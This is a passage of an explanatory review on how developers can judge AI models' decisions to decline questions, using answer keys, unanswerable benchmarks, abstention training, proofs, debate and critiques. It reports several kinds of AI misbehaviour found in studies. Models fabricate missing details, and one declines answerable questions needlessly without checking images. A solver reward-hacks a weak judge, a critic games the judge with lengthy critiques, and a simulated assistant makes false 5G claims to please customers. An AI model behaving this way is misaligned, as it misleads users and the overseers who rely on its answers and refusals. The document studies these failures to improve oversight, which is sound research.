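Human experts can recognise that a question is unsolved and can sometimes confirm or refute a proposed solution. But if a model declines a question, and the answer it gives when forced to respond is too difficult for anyone to check, experts can't tell whether it could have solved the problem. The panel should record that decline as unresolved, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain questions, and can return to it if someone later finds the answer. Nie and colleagues plan to keep their collection up to date in the same way.

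## When can tasks with checkable answers take the place of knowledge?

A developer who can't tell whether a model was right to decline a question can test the model on other questions that have known answers. A model that declines the right questions about well-documented railway stations may also decline the right ones about obscure stations. The developer can also train the model on questions about well-documented stations and rely on it to apply what it learns to obscure ones. Either way, the developer doesn't need to know the answers about obscure stations, but has to assume that the model decides when to decline in the same way for both kinds of question.

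Four kinds of task make this possible, and each gives different evidence about a decline:

| Kind of task | Example | How to grade a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer key | The opening year of a well-documented station | Compare the model's forced answers with the key |
| Question built to be unanswerable | A dog's dose per kilogram, without the dog's weight | Declining is right by design |
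| Proof that a computer can check | An open problem in mathematics | A valid proof by the same model shows that it could have answered |
| Question that time will settle | Whether a patient will test positive for Lyme disease | Compare a forced answer, recorded in advance, with the outcome |

### A consistency check on SimpleQA

Developers can use an answer key to test whether a technique makes a model decline the right questions, before they apply it where they have no key. Kalai and colleagues ran such a test in February 2026 with SimpleQA and four leading models of the time. They used a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it output "I don't know".

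The table shows the effect of the check per 100 questions. The first two columns come from ordinary questions with no stated scoring rule, and the numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns come from questions with an open rubric, which stated the penalty in the question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy with open rubric | Score at L = 1 with open rubric |
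|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

On ordinary questions, the check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost, so it is worth using when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. But it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

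With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, models were instructed never to abstain, so the researchers had each model instead pick the better of its two answers. The small gain in accuracy there came from having a second try rather than from declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining everything.

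The check doesn't need an answer key, so a developer could also use it on the rash question. But it catches only errors that vary from one try to the next, and Yue and Vance found that a model can repeat the same wrong answer many times. After the check, about 37% of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave were wrong, compared with about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer needs an answer key to measure these error rates, which may be quite different for rashes.

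### Questions built to be unanswerable

Test designers can avoid forced answers by writing questions that nobody could answer. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. *AbstentionBench* has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones that show when a model abstains too often.

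The questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the answer depends on personal opinion, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the question rests on a false premise, the question leaves out a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. An AI judge decides whether each response abstains. It matched human labels 88% of the time, although *TIAR* (2026), which uses the same judge, reports 82.3% accuracy. Because the judge makes this many errors, small differences between models mean little.

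Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier. Some were nearly perfect on a set of famously unanswered questions, but models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of Llama did little better than small ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

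The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In most situations, abstention improved during training on preference data and then worsened when the developers began rewarding correct answers to checkable tasks. Preference training is therefore not always the stage that teaches a model to guess.

Newer models still have trouble with such questions. Gu and colleagues found that the commercial and open models they tested abstained on only 19–41% of questions with missing information. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". They still chose a wrong option 12% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

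*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* used a similar test, replacing the correct option with a wrong one. This raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of the eight models. A model that doesn't know the answer may not notice that the correct option is missing, so some of these models may have declined for lack of knowledge in both versions. Even so, their abstention rates mostly reflected general caution.

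A model can also do well on unanswerable questions while declining too many answerable ones. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, GPT-6 Astra was among ten models that correctly replied "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of 36 runs. But it gave the same reply in 39% of runs on questions about recognising what an image showed, all of which had answers. It usually did so without opening an image.

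On the recognition questions that needed a map, Astra declined in 59% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol declined in 8% and was right in 78% of the rest. With one point for a right answer and none for declining, Astra would score higher only if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.6 points.

### Training that pays for abstaining

Developers can train a model directly on Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule if they have an answer key. Mohamadi, Wang and Li call this Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, on difficult competition problems from MATH. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained, so its answers to the problems that another copy declined can substitute for the answers that copy would have given if forced.

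| Penalty (L) | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | No-penalty copy's success on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

Each figure in the last column is below its threshold, so declining those problems as a group was right. Even with 75.2% of them solved, answering the problems declined at a penalty of 10 would have lost about 1.7 points per problem on average. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 clearly declined problems selectively, since the no-penalty copy solved 33.6% of them compared with 88.5% of all problems.

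Comparing neighbouring rows reveals some needless declines that these averages can hide. The penalty-2 copy gives 1.8 fewer right answers per 100 problems than the penalty-1 copy, but only 0.2 fewer wrong ones. About 90% of the answers given up were therefore right, well above the 67% threshold. Between the penalty-5 and penalty-10 copies, about 88% of the answers given up were right, just under the 91% threshold, so the extra caution was worthwhile. The copies were trained separately, so a difference as small as the one between the penalty-1 and penalty-2 copies could be noise.

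Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles and give individual examples. In five puzzles, the no-penalty copy was right in 86–100% of its tries, but the penalty-10 copy declined 69–100% of the time. The no-penalty copy's success rate was above the 91% threshold in three of the five, so declining those was a mistake if that rate is a fair guide to what the penalty-10 copy could do. The rate was below the threshold in the other two, but a person who saw a model decline a puzzle it could solve seven times in eight might well call that timid.

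A developer can recover some answers lost to needless declines by passing the declined problems to a copy that declines less often. On MATH, a chain that started with the penalty-10 copy and ended with the penalty-1 copy got 88.5% of problems right, the same as the no-penalty copy, but got 6.9% wrong, compared with 11.4% for the no-penalty copy.

To see whether the habit carried over, the researchers trained a small model on MedMCQA, a set of short medical questions, and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length. With a penalty of 2, the answers it gave were right 75.5% of the time on MedMCQA and 72.8% on MedQA. With a penalty of 5, accuracy rose to 87.0% and 85.7%, but the model answered only 7% and 6% of the questions.

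That is good evidence that the model could still pick out the questions it was likely to get right. How often it answered was less stable. The penalty-1 copy answered 54% of the short questions and 76% of the long ones, although the two sets were almost equally hard for the no-penalty copy. Training with a penalty of 1 gained about 10 points per 100 questions over always answering on the familiar set, and about 5 on the new one.

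The checkable tasks may also need to carry the same penalty for wrong answers as the tasks they stand in for. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with several penalties and stated in each prompt which one applied. Its abstention rate varied by 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for copies trained separately on each penalty. A developer who trains a model to be cautious on trivia therefore can't count on it becoming more cautious when a user asks about a rash.

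### Rewarding accurate confidence

A different approach trains the model to state its confidence and leaves the decision to decline until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of naming the railway station's opening year correctly. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36.

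A model with probability p of being right gets the highest average reward, p², by stating q = p. That average rises with p, so the model still gains by finding better answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. With an unlimited logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average about −0.19. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

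Damani and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) reports that the method reduced calibration error by up to 90% without lowering accuracy. The tests included six datasets the model hadn't trained on. Training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse.

A developer can accept an answer only when the stated confidence, q, is above the threshold for the current penalty. One model can then serve every penalty, unlike a copy trained with Reinforced Hesitation. But the confidence has to be accurate near the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally on MATH at low penalties. With a penalty of 10, the confidence method got 42.7% of problems right and 2.6% wrong, while Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

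Calibration may also not carry over to every subject. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with a similar reward on trivia had a calibration error of roughly 16 points on trivia and 33 on school mathematics.

### Training on one unanswerable question

Very little training may be enough if the model can already tell that information is missing. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth.

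The researchers gave one copy of the model a short instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. A second copy, without the instruction, wrote 32 responses to the payphone problem. Training then moved the second copy's word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the first. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the second copy on 744 questions, still without the instruction. Neither copy received an answer key or a label marking the payphone problem as unanswerable.

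| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Original, given the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |

The improvement extended beyond arithmetic. On unanswerable versions of graduate-level science questions, the abstention rate nearly tripled, to 72.5%, and it also rose substantially on history questions. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention didn't improve. The improvement therefore seems to have depended on the missing information, though two of the other unanswerable problems they tried barely changed the results.

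Whether the training is an improvement depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. The training raised success on unanswerable questions by 39 points and lowered success on answerable ones by 3.5 points. If every success counts equally, it helps overall only when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, and in the test set more than 50% were.

The history and science questions covered new subjects, but like the payphone problem, they lacked necessary information that the test designers had deleted. A question about the year an obscure station opened is complete, so the model has to recognise that it never learned the answer. These results don't show that training on the payphone problem would help it do that.

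### What a proof checker can't confirm

People can use computer-checked proofs to confirm answers that nobody knew before. A model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't need to know whether the statement is true.

Scott Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs in Lean. His *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, also with a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest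 problems whose solutions are easy to check.

If a model had said in September that it didn't know whether the conjecture was true, no checker could have graded that reply. The October proof shows that some AI system could answer the question, but not that this model could have. To find out, the developer would have to make the same model attempt a proof. A valid proof would show that it could have answered. Even a hundred failed attempts would only be evidence that declining was sensible, because a later attempt might succeed.

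OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in August 2026 that the company had tried other major problems without success, besides the ten its model had solved (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Given that effort, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that the model would have been right to decline the unsolved problems at the time. But that conclusion might not hold if the model had more computing time.

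P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). A model that says it doesn't know the answer is almost certainly right, but the only evidence for this is that nobody has produced an accepted proof.

Outside mathematics, another model's answer can serve the same purpose as a proof. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of the recognition questions in all three of its runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Those 12 answers disprove Astra's reply that the evidence was insufficient. They don't prove that Astra could have answered, although a model that declines without opening an image has made little attempt. Opus didn't answer the other 13 correctly every time,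 but that doesn't confirm that Astra was right about them. Only the answer key shows that they were answerable.

The exception is that people can sometimes prove that a question has no answer. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. In the rash case, a dermatologist can similarly describe a patient with ringworm and a patient with Lyme disease who both fit the user's description. Nobody can give such a demonstration when a model declines an answerable question because it lacks the knowledge to answer it.

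### Waiting for the outcome

The answers to some questions become checkable only later. If a model declines to diagnose a patient's rash, a blood test weeks later may show whether the patient has Lyme disease. When the model declines, the developer can make it answer anyway, record that answer without showing it to the user, and grade it after the test.

Forecasting questions, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, have the advantage that the answer can't already be in the model's training data. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the model was right to decline. If the model privately gave the bill a 60% chance of passing, the bill's failure wouldn't prove that estimate wrong.

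A developer therefore has to judge declined forecasts as a group, by checking whether the answers the AI gave when forced to answer were right less often than the threshold required. This takes many questions about separate events. Evaluators also have to avoid treating a decline as a mistake just because the outcome seems obvious afterwards.

Waiting for the real outcome is often too slow for training. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to evaluators before they rate the response. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, an assistant could please customers by claiming that a phone had 5G when the listing had no information about it. A customer who saw what happened after buying the phone would have less reason to reward that claim.

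Models trained on this delayed feedback served users' interests better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. User satisfaction stayed high, and some evidence suggested that the benefit carried over to other tasks. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect.

When evaluators judge abstention from simulated outcomes instead of real ones, the harder problem is that the simulator has to contain the right answer. A shop simulation can look up whether a phone has 5G. But if a medical simulation is built on the assumption that a rash is ringworm, it will show the patient recovering after using ringworm cream, and the evaluator will reward a confident diagnosis of ringworm even if the rash is something else.

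### Do checkable questions resemble the rest?

All the successful tests of transfer described above used questions with known answers or questions built to be unanswerable, because nobody could have scored the tests otherwise. They show that a habit can carry over to a new subject or format, but they can't show directly that it carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

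Results on checkable questions may not carry over to questions evaluators can't check, because test writers usually take their answer keys from documents, and a well-documented fact is likely to appear many times in a model's training data. In a simplified theoretical setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate after its initial training on text will be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in that text. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, but they often invent the birthdays of little-known people. A model may therefore learn to rely on familiarity as a cue, which works well for capitals and badly for obscure facts.

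Suppose a model learns on well-documented stations to answer whenever its confidence is above 75%. On those stations, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, these answers earn 0.2 points each on average. On obscure stations, the model states the same confidence but is right only 55% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.8 points per answer. An evaluator who doesn't know the answers couldn't tell that the model does worse on the obscure stations.

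The same model can also behave very differently across subjects that people can check. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate of any model on every benchmark, but it still answered 17% of the unanswerable questions on a reading test and 54% on a medical one. A developer who had tested it only on reading would have badly underestimated how often it would guess about medicine.

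Errors also tend to do less harm in checkable tasks. If a program catches an invalid proof, the error only wastes computing time, whereas a wrong answer that nobody can check may mislead a user. Training on checkable tasks therefore needs to penalize errors according to the harm they would do in uncheckable tasks.

A developer can estimate how well a model's habit of declining will carry over to new subjects by holding back whole subjects from training instead of random questions. If a model trained on geography and sport also declines the right questions in law and medicine, it is more likely to do so in a subject with no answer key. If its results get steadily worse as the subjects become less familiar, the developer should expect them to be worse still in the subject with no answer key. Experts can then audit a small sample from that subject.

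Developers can also record what a model does with questions that are open today and grade it on those that people or other models later solve. Suppose a model declines 100 open problems, but the developer also makes it attempt each one and records the answers. Within a year, others solve ten of the problems, and the model's answers to three of those ten prove correct. Its success rate on the other 90 is probably below 30%, because the easiest problems usually get solved first, but nobody can measure that rate until someone solves the remaining problems.

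## Can debate, critiques or cited sources inform an evaluator who does not know?

An evaluator who has no answer key and can't wait for one can ask another AI for help. In the rash case, a second model could argue that the patch might be Lyme disease, point out weaknesses in the ringworm diagnosis, or find a medical page for the rater to read. Each gives the rater something to check. But a model that can write a misleading answer can also write a misleading argument, so the help is useful only if the rater catches more errors with it than without it.

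### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI models and a human judge:

1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most that was true and useful.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

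The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model does best by being honest, because its opponent will expose anything false.

In theory, debate lets a judge settle claims that are too large to check directly. Suppose one model, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and another, Bob, disputes it. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that number is prime.

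Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a judge program that couldn't otherwise see the image. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. They also point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

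### Experiments with reading questions

Several experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both didn't make judges more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Judges saw extracts from the passage and had limited time with the full text, and some also saw the arguments.

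These judges could abstain, and the incentives at first favoured abstaining when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised that threshold to 75%. The table shows the judgments after the second round.

| Threshold and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60%, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75%, without arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
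| 75%, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference, but the judges responded sensibly to the higher threshold. Under it, those who read arguments gave about 7.5 fewer right answers per 100 and 7.4 fewer wrong ones. If the questions were equally hard in both rounds, only about half of the answers they withheld would have been right, well below the 75% threshold. People can evidently decline fairly well when they are rewarded for it, even if a debate doesn't help them find the answer.

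Debate did help in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges couldn't read the story at all. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

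*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy in the two studies.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Single adviser | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | – |
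| GPT-4 Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, AI judging (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges came close to the 89% accuracy that people in earlier work had achieved by reading the stories. The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence made up 65% of the total, and 94% of them were right. The rest must have been right about 77% of the time, so a strict cut-off would also have discarded many correct judgments.

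### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is whether the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks but can trust. Parrish and colleagues' judges could read part of the passage, so they had less to learn from the arguments. In the later studies, judges learned about the story only from the debaters, and each debater could quote lines that the other had left out.

Khan and colleagues used AI judges to test how much quotes matter. The judges' accuracy fell when debaters could only argue and rose when they could only quote. The researchers note that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

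*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine kinds of task, including mathematics, science and questions about images. All the judges were AI models. When only the debaters could read the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On tasks with no hidden article, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

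The debaters' skill matters too. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than Michael and colleagues' human debaters and often repeated itself, which may explain why its debates were no better than its consultancies. It was also poor at defending a wrong answer as an adviser. Judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the dishonest adviser was human.

This suggests that debate could help a rater more with the railway station than with the rash. A debater can quote a newspaper report of the station's opening, and software can confirm that the quote appears in the report. For the rash, a debater can quote a medical page on what ringworm looks like, but has no page to quote on what this particular user has.

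### What recent experiments add

Raters usually start with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o acted as the debaters or as an adviser, and could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters' only advantage in that study was better general knowledge of the subject, as they had no hidden text.

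| Study and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still had it after an adviser argued against it. Debate protected judges with mainstream views from being misled much better than it protected sceptics. For sceptics, its advantage over a single adviser wasn't statistically significant.

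Carro and colleagues' larger gain is less impressive than it looks. Their judges began below the 50% expected by chance, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half held a false belief about the topic. At the end, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were right, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

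In the same study, debate had mixed effects when AI models replaced people as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Another reason for caution is that real models aren't wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that a model was right most of the time, and chose questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Participants who read its arguments for both answers before talking to it were more accurate when it was wrong, but not overall. A rater who always trusted the model would have been right 75% of the time, which is harder to beat than the 50% from trusting an adviser who lies on half the questions.

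The evidence that lies are harder to defend is also weaker when listeners are uninformed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opponent, so they don't test debate itself, but they suggest that an uninformed judge would rely mostly on the opponent to expose false claims.

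### What the theory assumes about the judge

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of debate catch false claims with only a few human judgments. But according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these proofs treat the human judgments as defining what is correct, so they don't cover a rater who wrongly thinks every Lyme rash looks like a bullseye. The paper instead allows for human mistakes, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone has to supply limits on both rates for each application.

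Carro and colleagues' review describes further work on the same weakness. In a 2026 analysis, Voudouris and colleagues found that consistent errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed using varied juries. A 2025 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues addresses "obfuscated arguments", which are so long and complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the false step. In a debate about a rash, the judge might see a detailed case for ringworm and an opponent who could say only that something in it must be wrong.

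### Debates in which "I don't know" can't win

In most of these experiments, the judge is told that one of two answers is correct. Neither debater can argue that nobody knows, and a judge who suspects this still has to choose. If 20 of 100 training questions have no answer, the judge will reward the more persuasive made-up answer on all 20.

Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain, but an abstention recorded only the judge's own doubt, and every question still had a right answer. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could give a probability such as 50%, but they had to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, even though the debaters later rated about 10% of those answers as completely ambiguous. Michael and colleagues recognise that this approach wouldn't work for real users, whose unclear questions may need more information before anyone commits to an answer.

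In Kenton and colleagues' "open debate", one debater chose which answer to defend and the opponent defended the other. This is closer to judging a real model's response. Judges noticed the debater's wrong choices much more often than a single adviser's, but they also rejected its right choices somewhat more often. The debater could not choose "the question can't be answered".

Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem in their original proposal. Both debaters may argue for the same answer, and the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

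They also describe the risk of rewarding doubt too generously. If a debater can always win by arguing that nothing is certain, every debate will end in "I don't know". A developer would notice that, but it is harder to notice the opposite failure, where a debater gives an answer when it should admit ignorance and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

### A debate over answerability

One way to apply Irving and colleagues' idea is to give the two sides different jobs. The answerer has to give and defend an answer. The sceptic has to show that the available evidence doesn't settle the question, by presenting a rival answer that also fits it. The judge then decides whether anything in the evidence rules out the rival answer.

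In the rash case, the answerer says the patch is ringworm and quotes a medical page that describes a red, spreading ring. The sceptic quotes another page that describes an early Lyme rash in similar terms, and gives the example of a patient who never noticed the tick bite. The answerer replies that ringworm usually itches and flakes. The sceptic points out that the user didn't mention itching or flaking.

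A rater with no medical training can check that last point by rereading the user's message. Nothing in it rules out Lyme disease, so the sceptic wins the debate, and a model was right to decline to diagnose the rash. If the user had written that the patch was itchy and flaky and that they hadn't been anywhere with ticks, the answerer could have cited those details as evidence against Lyme disease. The sceptic would then have had to explain them or suggest a better alternative diagnosis.

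The debate checks whether the question can be answered. In Backus and Little's theory, this kind of check makes it safe for good experts to admit they don't know. But the design has three weaknesses.

A rival answer that fits the evidence may still be very unlikely, so a rule that required only a possible rival would let the sceptic win almost every time. If one in ten such rashes were Lyme disease, ringworm would be 90% likely, and declining would be right only if a wrong answer lost more than nine times as many points as a right one gained. The debaters therefore have to argue about how common each disease is, and the judge needs to know the penalty for a wrong answer. The judge can't learn either from the user's message.

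The evidence also has to be genuine. A rater can see whether the user mentioned itching, but can't tell whether Lyme rashes look the way the sceptic describes. Software can check that a quoted sentence appears on a reputable page, so the rater only has to judge whether the sentence applies to the case.

Finally, a win for the answerer shows that the question was answerable, but not that the original model could have answered it. The same is true when another system finds a proof. To test whether the original model could have answered, the developer would have to make it play the answerer, with the tools it originally had, and repeat the debate in case it won once by a lucky guess.

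No published experiment appears to have tested this design. Machcha and colleagues' medical questions would be a good starting point, since each has an original version and a version with an important clue removed. Lay judges could decide whether each version was answerable, some after a debate and some without one. If debate helped, the judges who saw one would accept more declines on the edited questions than the other judges, but no more on the originals. A third group with a single adviser would show whether the benefit came from having an opponent.

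### AI critiques

A critique is a form of debate that takes less work, in which one model answers and another looks for faults. It may help a rater notice errors, but a critic rewarded for getting answers rejected also has an incentive to attack correct ones.

The earlier scoring formula shows why both effects matter. Suppose a rater working alone catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model then gains from answering whenever it is more than 20% likely to be right. These invented figures show what different critiques could do:

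| Help for the rater | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% | Above 20% |
| A careful critic | 70% | 15% | Above 82% |
| A critic that attacks everything | 70% | 30% | Never |

The two critics catch equally many errors, but the careful one brings the threshold close to the intended 75%, while the aggressive one teaches the model to decline every question.

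In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested critiques during training on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. One model learned to be both solver and critic. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the solver's accuracy fell as training continued. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the answer key. The critic improved best accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

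The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point.

Their training had no separate score for abstention. A response without a final answer in the required format received a negative reward, so a solver that declined by omitting one scored worse than a solver whose wrong answer the judge rejected. A developer who wanted to train abstention with critiques would have to give declining its own score. The critic's job would also change, because the best criticism of a needless "I don't know" is a correct answer with reasons to believe it.

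A critic also has to know more than the person or model it is helping. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Too large a gap in ability is also a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method was less successful with stronger supervised models.

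### Quotes a rater can check

When an answer cites a source, a rater can check whether the source supports the answer instead of whether the answer is true, which is often much easier. Someone who doesn't know when a station opened can still see whether a quoted sentence from a local history supports the answer "1884".

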